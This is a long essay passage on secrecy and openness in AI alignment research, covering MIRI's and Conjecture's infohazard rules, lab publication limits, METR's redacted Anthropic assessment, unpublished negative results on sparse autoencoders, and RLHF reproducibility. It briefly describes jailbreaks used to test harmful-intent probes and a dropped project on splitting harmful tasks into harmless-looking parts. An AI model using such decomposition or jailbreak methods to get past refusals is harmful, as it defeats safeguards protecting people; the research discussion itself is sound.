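Secrecy may not have caused the failure. MIRI had described the project as blue-sky research from the start, and most blue-sky research fails even when it is done openly. Soares also had some reason to expect little from outside feedback, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

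In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it put more hope in an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also planned to explain its views to as broad an audience as it could, although in 2018 it had said that outreach wasn't what it was best at.

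### Six people in a bubble

The fullest inside account of this secrecy concerns a later, smaller project. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a written conversation on LessWrong between Kwa and two other users, which his teammates later joined. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full time until March and quarter time after that. The team began with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in six.

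The team first tried to understand the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. Later it turned to idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa says that for most of the year the team would pick a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

As Kwa understood the rules, the project had one information bubble. Ideas from Soares could not leave it without his approval, but the team could share its own ideas at its discretion. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because they were close to insights about building more capable AI. By Kwa's account, Soares reasoned that good researchers could manage without the models, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

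The trouble came from ideas that were partly Soares's and partly the team's. The project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, so almost anything the team came up with owed something to him. Before sharing an idea, they would have had to discuss at length which other ideas it touched on and which it had grown out of. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a LessWrong post about secrets that could do harm if they spread, describes a related problem. Someone who knows a secret may drift towards research that leads them to the same idea again, and then honestly believe that they found it independently. As Polanyi would have predicted, people who have learned a way of thinking can't easily list what it contains, so they may be unable to follow a rule that requires them to separate out the borrowed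 parts.

Late in the project the team talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He pointed out so many problems with their research, and with their account of how it would help, that Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. Shlegeris's main point was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to remain. He didn't need any secret models to see this, and an outsider could have told the team in the first month.

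Kwa's teammates remember the year differently. Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project was a failure if judged by whether it solved any part of alignment. Hebbar was still working on a direction that he said would never have started without Soares. Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. He thought they had often lost months on work that Soares didn't see as promising, and guessed that Soares had held back partly to test their research taste. Secrecy was one of several problems, since the team was also inexperienced and rarely saw its mentor, and Kwa admits that he was afraid to voice his disagreements with him.

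Bird Concept and colleagues print Soares's reply at the end of the conversation. He had only skimmed the conversation, but he thought it lacked context. As he remembered it, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had offered money but was reluctant to give much personal attention. They settled for a little of his attention, with some sadness on both sides. He saw the apparently avoidable mistakes as known downsides of that compromise, and added that the hopes driving the project had not been his.

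In the discussion that followed, Soares also disputed what the rule was. He said that under his agreement with Hebbar, the team owed its secrecy to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to him. He said he had tried to tell the whole team this at various times, perhaps without success. Kwa then corrected his own account, saying that Soares had demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases and that the team had otherwise preferred to ask him first. It seems that some team members spent a year under a stricter rule than Soares, its supposed author, had in mind.

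### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an alignment company founded in London in 2022, tried to avoid this kind of muddle by writing its rules down. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published that year, covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code that trains networks faster. The company said explicitly that the policy didn't cover threats to its reputation. The policy also covers Conjecture's interest in a published technique, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

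Conjecture classes every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and everything connected with it is secret unless the members agree in writing to an exception. They may tell colleagues that they work on something secret, but nothing more. Private information may be shared with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, but nobody may post it on a forum or put it in a paper. Anyone may hear about a public project. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to everything.

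At Conjecture, new projects that could conceivably advance AI capabilities started as secret. To make one private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make it public, the members had to agree again and persuade a strong majority of a panel of trusted outsiders, which Conjecture was still assembling. Conjecture could later reclassify public information as secret if it proved particularly sensitive, but it told staff to assume that anything they had already shared was permanently out.

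Conjecture justified the short lists with some arithmetic. If each person independently keeps a secret with probability p, then n people all keep it with probability pⁿ. For 30 people, that probability is 74 per cent if p is 0.99, 21 per cent if p is 0.95 and 4 per cent if p is 0.9. For five people, it is 77 per cent if p is 0.95. People in one office don't leak independently, since they hear the same gossip and copy each other's habits, but a short list is safer even without independence.

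The policy explains in detail who may know a dangerous idea, but largely leaves project leads and the coordinator to judge which ideas are dangerous. Under the policy, staff should also share secret and private information by word of mouth and avoid writing it down where possible. This makes leaks less likely, but it deliberately keeps knowledge unwritten, and that knowledge will disappear if the few people on the list leave.

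### What is a leak worth?

The two sides disagree about whether the expected benefit of sharing the work outweighs the expected harm. Suppose a secret project succeeds with probability s, and success is worth V. Sharing the work adds g to the probability of success, through feedback and other people building on it, but brings a probability r of harm of size H. Secrecy is worth sV, and sharing is worth (s + g)V − rH. Sharing is therefore better when gV is greater than rH.

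Kwa worried about a case in which r, the chance that sharing ideas greatly speeds up AI, is the same whether or not the project succeeds. His team had little chance of a big success, so if sharing its ideas carried a 15 per cent chance of greatly speeding up AI, the project could easily do more harm than good. For example, if sharing doubles the chance of success, s, from 5 to 10 per cent, and the harm would be as large as the benefit, V, then the secret project is worth 0.05V, while the shared one is worth 0.10V − 0.15V = −0.05V, which is worse than not doing the project at all.

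Kwa also estimated r in reply to a reader who found the danger hard to believe, stressing that every number was very rough. He put the chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for building more capable AI at 15 per cent. If it was useful, he thought the chance of it spreading was 15 per cent if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if they talked to lots of people without publishing. He concluded that the danger was between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent. He would have said 7 to 22.5 per cent earlier, when he had more confidence in Soares's methods.

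In the example above, the break-even point is 5 per cent. All of Kwa's earlier estimates favour secrecy, while his later ones fall on both sides of it. Careful sharing would also bring less feedback, so the low end makes sharing look slightly better than it is. Kwa remarked that it is hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance for claims like this. The decision therefore depends on a number that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, and people who disagree about it can't settle it by discussing the evidence, because much of that is secret.

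The assumption that r is fixed is also questionable. A team that has found nothing has little to leak, so Kwa suggested staying open until the results became impressive and going private then. Someone who shared the team's original worry would answer that the hazard is the way of thinking, which spreads long before there are any results. Soares said only that he might have ideas that could speed up AI. That is a weaker claim than being confident in any one of them, since most ideas don't work.

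Defenders of secrecy can point out that a group can publish a secret later but can't take back a publication. They also argue that alignment researchers need to succeed before other people build dangerous AI, so an idea that helps both groups equally may still do harm when the second group has far more people and money. Even repeating a published idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. If MIRI's researchers were right about themselves, secrecy also raises s, because they think better when they don't have to censor their thoughts.

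Critics doubt that the ideas are so powerful. They say AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, and a hunch from an alignment researcher doesn't help them learn which ones work. Someone too frightened to test an insight will also keep overrating it. Publishing later becomes less valuable the longer researchers wait, as MIRI admitted in 2018, because others have less time to build on the work and are more likely to have duplicated it. Secrecy can also isolate researchers. A member of the LessWrong team advised a friend who was looking for alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly, because people who hold them often find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all.

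I think the critics are right about the usual case, if "usual" means a small team with no striking results. But such a team doesn't have to publish everything. Suppose Kwa's team had consulted one outside critic in the first month, and that critic had a 5 per cent chance of leaking something. If there was a 15 per cent chance that the ideas were useful to anyone, the chance of leaking something useful was 0.75 per cent, so the conversation would have been worth having if it raised the project's chance of success by one percentage point. It might also have saved several people months of work.

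### When the secret is worth money

Unlike MIRI, AI companies have products to protect, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether they withhold research for safety, to stay ahead of competitors or to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, as Axios noted in 2018. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did restrict what staff could publish and post from about 2022, but they did so as they began to sell products and race each other. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Such a delay protects a commercial lead, though it would also slow the spread of a dangerous technique.

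A former OpenAI employee anonymously told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. This affected which projects people were willing to start, he said, since nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. Projects that are never started leave no draft to leak or release. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI would be had to clear a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections from one company, but if they are accurate, the motive was reputation, because a review meant to contain dangerous information would be at least as strict with a paper announcing a new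 capability as with one reporting a flaw.

Some employees could not speak freely even after they left. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed, and the company soon released most former employees from the promise. Conjecture asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which protect information, and these restated its infohazard policy. A non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's is hard to defend as a safety measure because it forbids criticism even when it is based entirely on public facts.

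Anthropic's dispute over a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is harder to classify. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data so METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

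METR had negotiated some protection for readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A summary is a poor substitute for evidence that ambiguous, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently.

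Redactions on this scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said that they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day as the November assessment, describes every redaction that mattered to its findings. METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This kind of access lets at least one outsider disagree with a company using evidence the public can't see.

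Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave two reasons: the information was highly commercially sensitive, and it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The second reason serves safety and profit equally well, since withholding a research shortcut slows competing AI development and also protects the company's lead.

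Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He said that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request helps to separate the motives, because a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI and so can't use a shortcut. Anthropic could object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, as Conjecture's arithmetic implies, but it had already accepted that risk when it showed the evidence to METR.

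## What becomes of experiments that fail?

Some alignment research goes unpublished because it didn't work. A negative result is a finding that a method failed or that an expected effect didn't appear. Researchers say that unpublished negative results end up in the "file drawer."

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers had never written up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Franco's team could count the missing results because it started from a list of funded experiments. Nobody keeps such a list for alignment research, so people learn about its unpublished failures mainly from researchers who mention their own.

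### The idea or the execution?

The inventor of a method that works rarely has to prove that the code was right, but a method can fail because the idea is wrong or because of a bug, a bad setting or too little data. The newcomer with the failed sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have reported that SAEs find nothing in language models, when the problem was a few missing settings.

Lee sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. Most abandoned projects are probably in the last group when researchers give up on them. To show that the idea is at fault, a researcher has to tune the method properly, try other models and datasets, and rule out bugs. That takes at least as much work as a successful paper, because one good demonstration is enough to show that a method can work, but even after a hundred failures it might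 still work in the next setting.

Researchers also get even less credit for writing up a failed experiment than for most other write-ups. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, points out that reviewers often reject negative results and that few people cite them.

Lee thinks it was reasonable for researchers to leave failed experiments unpublished. If finding a record of someone's failure takes more work than repeating the experiment, it makes sense to repeat it. This reasoning applies to machine learning experiments that take an afternoon, but not to ones that take months. Lee argues that language models have now made these records easy to search for, but hasn't tested whether this would help.

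### Ten teams, one paper

If ten teams independently try a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that all ten find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. There is therefore about a 40 per cent chance that at least one team finds an effect. That team writes a paper, and the others move on without publishing. The paper's statistics may be faultless, but its readers will think the chance of a false positive was at most 5 per cent.

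The nine missing results would settle whether the method works. If it did, and each team had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, exactly one success in ten attempts would happen about four times in a million, compared with about 32 times in a hundred if it didn't.

If the ten teams work one after another for three months each, they use 30 months in total. If the first team published its failure and everyone believed it, the other nine would save 27 months, and the writing would take perhaps one month. The first team may have made a mistake, so the others shouldn't all believe it, but even if they wait for three independent failures before giving up, publication saves 21 months. (Teams that work at the same time save less.) Lee points out that nobody notices the waste. Researchers find out when a rival's success has scooped them, but they don't see the failures that rivals never publish.

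Psychology offers a rough measure of how much selective reporting can distort a literature. Some journals accept Registered Reports, which they commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. According to figures Lee cites, 96 per cent of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports. Selective reporting may not explain the whole 52-point gap, because psychologists may save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

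Failed experiments can also be published as successes. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93 per cent claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the standard method.

### "Surprisingly few negative results"

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case in alignment of failures being reported late. The essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes the method's popularity partly to Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and was mentoring many young researchers. It also credits Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified a single SAE feature.

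Researchers went on to publish many improved SAE designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They knew of two, one on separating facts about geography and one on making a model forget what it knew about bioweapons. They listed only three positive results, each a detailed study of a single example. A reader can't tell from two published failures whether the method seldom fails or its failures seldom get published.

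Kantamneni and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, then ran a much larger test using probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. An ordinary probe can use all of that activity, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples. If those features correspond to real concepts, SAE probes should do better when the data is poor, because they can fit fewer accidental patterns.

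The team collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, then repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To imitate a practitioner choosing a tool, the team picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this first with only the five baselines, then with SAE probes as additional options, to measure what the SAEs contributed.

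With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. It brought no meaningful gain with scarce data or imbalanced classes either. When labels were wrong or test prompts differed from the training data, the validation data was no longer a reliable basis for choosing a probe, so the team compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes did worse on average. One feature, for example, identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but didn't respond to the French translation.

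The team could also have reported a success if it had stopped one experiment earlier. Anthropic researchers had previously reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used a whole text instead of only its last token (a word or piece of a word). When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

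### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a related failure. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions even when the request included a jailbreak, which is text meant to bypass a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

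An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse. Probes that used five or more nearly matched the linear probe, but they did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which helped, but not enough.

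Smith and colleagues then couldn't say what had failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working as intended, or it may have one that the SAE missed. They had even become unsure whether a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had noticed through an SAE feature that only the harmless prompts in its data included questions, and fixing this flaw helped the linear probe as well.

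Even so, the team gave SAE research a lower priority and turned to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It said the probing result alone would not have justified the change. The team also considered other groups' negative results, the known defects of SAEs, and the difficulty of finding any convincing use in which SAEs beat simpler methods.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the choice of task. He expected that even a flawless SAE might not yield better probes, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought the field had shown bad judgement in choosing applications. His advice might have improved the experiment, but it was unpublished, and he added that he should probably write publicly about better applications instead of "leaving my thoughts in cranky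 google doc comments and slack messages".

Nanda replied that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse, but he thought the gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts. He agreed that the tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

Marks's objection to the sparse probe results is a good one, but it mostly doesn't apply to another of the team's measurements. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself, the probes' scores on new prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the extra chat training. The SAE was therefore losing relevant information, regardless of how the features are chosen. For simply catching harmful requests, the linear probe is the better choice.

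### Were the tests any good?

By 2026 researchers were questioning the tests that had made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look successful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions prevented from learning properly. One version had its feature directions frozen at random values, another had the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature frozen at random values, and a third could move its directions only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against the trained SAEs' 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with very few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts inside the model.

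The third version's directions were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Completely random directions did much worse at reconstruction, explaining 58 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 85 per cent for a trained SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also reports that, for a vision model, trained SAEs reconstruct activity better than ones with random directions while using fewer features. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against them, and the results don't support a much stronger conclusion.

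Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard test suite and found two tests on which an SAE can score worse the longer it trains. Chanin also trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. On nine of the suite's measures, each starting point produced a different winner. Researchers who run such a test once and publish the winner may be reporting chance, like the lucky team among the ten. The most reliable test in the audit was built on the probing work of Kantamneni and colleagues, with its 113 datasets, so the work behind their negative result also gave the field a better test.

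Some failures did turn out to come from how the experiment was run. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in some models a few enormous values account for nearly all the variance in the activations, and that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs them from different features each time it is trained. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 47 of the 50 most important features did not reappear in a second training run. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred in the affected models from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

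This fault probably doesn't explain the disappointing SAE results of 2025. Of the ten models Delisle and Tan examined, Gemma 2 9B was the least affected. Kantamneni and colleagues used that model for their main results, and DeepMind used its chat version.

The main defence of SAEs is to accept the negative results and claim less for the method. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs did badly at tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting it or making a model talk about it. They expect SAEs to do well when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as when asking what makes people click on a headline. This is sensible, and it fits DeepMind's experience with the flaw in its data. But they drew this distinction after the results it explains, and discovering some unknown concepts is less than the complete breakdown of a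 model's concepts that many people had hoped for. SAEs also need to be compared with strong baselines at discovery, since Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in datasets with ordinary probes, though less conveniently.

Researchers kept using SAEs after the failures were published. DeepMind released a new set later in 2025, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as a response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

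### Lab meetings in public

The harmful-intent test might never have come out if DeepMind had insisted on a paper. Smith and colleagues published it as one of several "snippets", which they thought didn't suit a paper but might be useful to other researchers.

Anthropic's interpretability team started the practice of publishing informal research notes. The June 2026 issue of its series, *Circuits Updates*, includes minor points that the team is unlikely ever to turn into a paper, and asks readers to treat them like a few minutes of a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind borrowed the format in 2024, and its first update is full of the practical detail that papers omit. DeepMind's team tried an Anthropic trick for reviving features that never activate and found that it worked less well than the existing method until they modified it. Of several other Anthropic suggestions,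 they adopted only one, a change to a single setting of the training algorithm. Google DeepMind has since published a fifth update.

A note like this takes far less work because its readers accept weaker evidence, but they have to guess whether "we tried it and it didn't help" reflects a bad idea or a bug. Even so, a newcomer who reads it knows to be suspicious of the trick and whom to ask about it.

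Individual researchers have less to lose by admitting failure, but fewer people read them. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), by the blogger BorisTheBrave, lists what didn't work out during a sabbatical, including an attempt to learn whether language models multiply with a version of a trick they use for addition. Readers complained that "failed" was too harsh for results that still showed something, so the sequel was called *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025). By then BorisTheBrave's main project was with Redwood Research, and the list includes only a sentence about it because Redwood has a high bar for publication.

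Another researcher's website has a short "why dropped" note for each abandoned project, which takes a minute to write. *Decomposition Jailbreak*, a project on splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, was dropped, according to its note, because success was hard to measure, the scope kept growing and someone else published similar work first. A second project ended because other work took priority. Neither note gives a flaw in the idea as a reason, which anyone thinking of picking up the project would want to know.

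Alignment research has no well-known workshop, prize or registry for negative results, though the Alignment Journal invites them and *Reproducibility* calls for funders to pay for conference workshops. Registered Reports would change the incentives more than any of these, because journals would agree to publish a study before the researchers knew its outcome. They would suit a large, well-defined test such as DeepMind's, but would do little for a hunch that a researcher drops after two months, because researchers don't write formal plans for hunches.

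## Can a method be reproduced from its paper alone?

Researchers can reproduce a result by rerunning the original code or by rebuilding the method from the paper's description. Neither shows that the paper's claim is true. To test that, they have to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the model, the prompts or the scoring rule, and see whether the claim still holds. One check can pass while another fails. Code can run perfectly even though a bug produces the whole effect, and a careful rebuild can fail because the paper omits one setting. When someone reports that a paper "doesn't replicate", it helps to know which check they tried.

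### Forty hours per paper

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They gave up on eight because they couldn't get the data or the hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. When they had both code and data, they at least partly reproduced six of seven papers (86 per cent). When they had only the data, they had to write the code from the paper, and at least partly reproduced five of fifteen (33 per cent). They fully reproduced only one of those five, which contained a single experiment.

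Seven of the ten attempts that failed without code ran out of time, so the 33 per cent measures what a competent stranger can do in a working week. Researchers who publish their code may also be more careful in general, and the percentages are rough because there were so few papers. But the team found that badly documented or incomplete code helped as much as tidy code. This makes sense if code is useful because it contains the researchers' decisions, even when nobody has explained them.

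The team deliberately didn't contact the original researchers because they believed the documentation should be enough. They cite Raff's earlier study of 255 papers, in which his success rate rose from 63.5 to 84 per cent after he contacted the papers' researchers. Evidently, those researchers could supply some of what their papers lacked.

### What OpenAI's papers left out

The best-documented case in alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's preferences. OpenAI published early versions with code in 2019 and 2020, but other groups found its methods hard to reproduce. Shengyi Huang led two reconstructions. The first, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), matched the learning curves of the 2019 code. The second, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch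 and colleagues, 2024), reproduced the 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than twenty details that mattered.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be described in a page. Developers first train a language model on examples written by people. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers to a prompt x, and train a reward model r to score the chosen answer y₁ above the rejected answer y₂ by minimising −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, they train the language model to maximise r(x, y) − β·KL, where KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. For this last step they use an algorithm called PPO, which limits the size of each update.

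Someone who implements a method exactly as its paper describes can still get a model that never stops generating text. The texts in a batch must be the same length, so programmers fill out the short ones with padding tokens. GPT-2 has no padding token, and many programmers use its end-of-text token instead. Because training ignores padding, it also ignores the end-of-text token, and the model doesn't learn to end its output. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

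The reward also depends on the ending, because the reward model learns to score an answer only at its end-of-text token. Its output anywhere else is meaningless. In one example, it gave values of around −5 at most words and 0.65 at the end. An answer without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave such answers a fixed reward of −1, as it had done in 2019 with answers that lacked a full stop in the right place.

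A penalty of −1 can be harsh or trivial, depending on the scale of the other rewards. OpenAI's 2019 paper mentioned that the rewards were normalised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the code shows how. It replaces each reward r with g·r + b, where

g = σ_T/σ_D and b = μ_T − g·μ_D.

Here μ_D and σ_D are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards on sample answers, and μ_T = 0 and σ_T = 1 are the targets. If the raw rewards average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, then g is 0.5 and b is −1.5. The code normalizes rewards this way before and after it trains the reward model, using answers from the original language model. The scale also determines how much the KL penalty matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as halving β. In 2020 OpenAI instead only shifted the rewards, so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Anyone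 who applied the 2019 normalization there would have changed that balance without knowing it.

The temperature is easier to miss. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the program divides the logits by a temperature before it turns them into probabilities and picks a token. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 81 per cent at 0.7. OpenAI's code divides by the temperature again when it calculates how probable the chosen tokens were, so that both calculations use the same probabilities. When Huang's team left out the second division in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

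### The same epsilon, two optimisers

The most surprising difference was in Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust a weight) and another, v, of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, and adds a small number ε so that it never divides by almost nothing. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also corrects them for being too small early on. OpenAI used the software library TensorFlow, while most researchers now use PyTorch, and the two libraries add ε at different points. At step t, with learning rate α and decay rates β₁ and β₂, PyTorch computes

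θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] / [√(vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)) + ε].

Multiplying the top and bottom by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) puts this in a form that is easy to compare:

PyTorch: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [√(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] · mₜ / [√vₜ + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ)]

TensorFlow: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [√(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] · mₜ / [√vₜ + ε]

The only difference is the factor √(1 − β₂ᵗ) next to ε. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, this factor is 0.03 at the first step, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. PyTorch's effective ε is therefore about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's at first, and the two versions slowly converge. This makes no difference for large gradients, but if a weight's gradient at the first step equals ε, PyTorch moves the weight by 0.5α and TensorFlow by only 0.03α.

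To measure the effect, Huang's team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's original code and fed them to PyTorch's Adam and to a TensorFlow-style Adam that they had written in PyTorch. After two epochs of training, the results were:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL per update | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
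| Share of updates that PPO had to limit | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest factor by which a token became likelier | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest factor (a token became less likely) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

This hardly affected the small GPT-2 model's final performance, but with the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version made the KL divergence spike, to 17.5 in one run.

In Collins's terms this is unrecognised knowledge, like the short lead that builders of the TEA laser copied without knowing it mattered. Nobody at OpenAI had a reason to write down where TensorFlow puts its ε. Even an exact copy of a program behaves the same only while its libraries and hardware stay the same. By 2023, running the original code required an old version of TensorFlow and a machine with eight 32-gigabyte graphics cards that only Amazon rented out. Part of OpenAI's data was also corrupted or lost.

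Papers can also be ambiguous where they look precise. OpenAI's 2020 paper gives the initial weights of the reward model's last layer as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the model. The code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call the missing square root a typo, but it may only be a difference in notation, since the second number in N can be either the variance or the standard deviation. A reader with only the paper would have to guess, and at a width of 768 the wrong guess makes the weights about 28 times too small.

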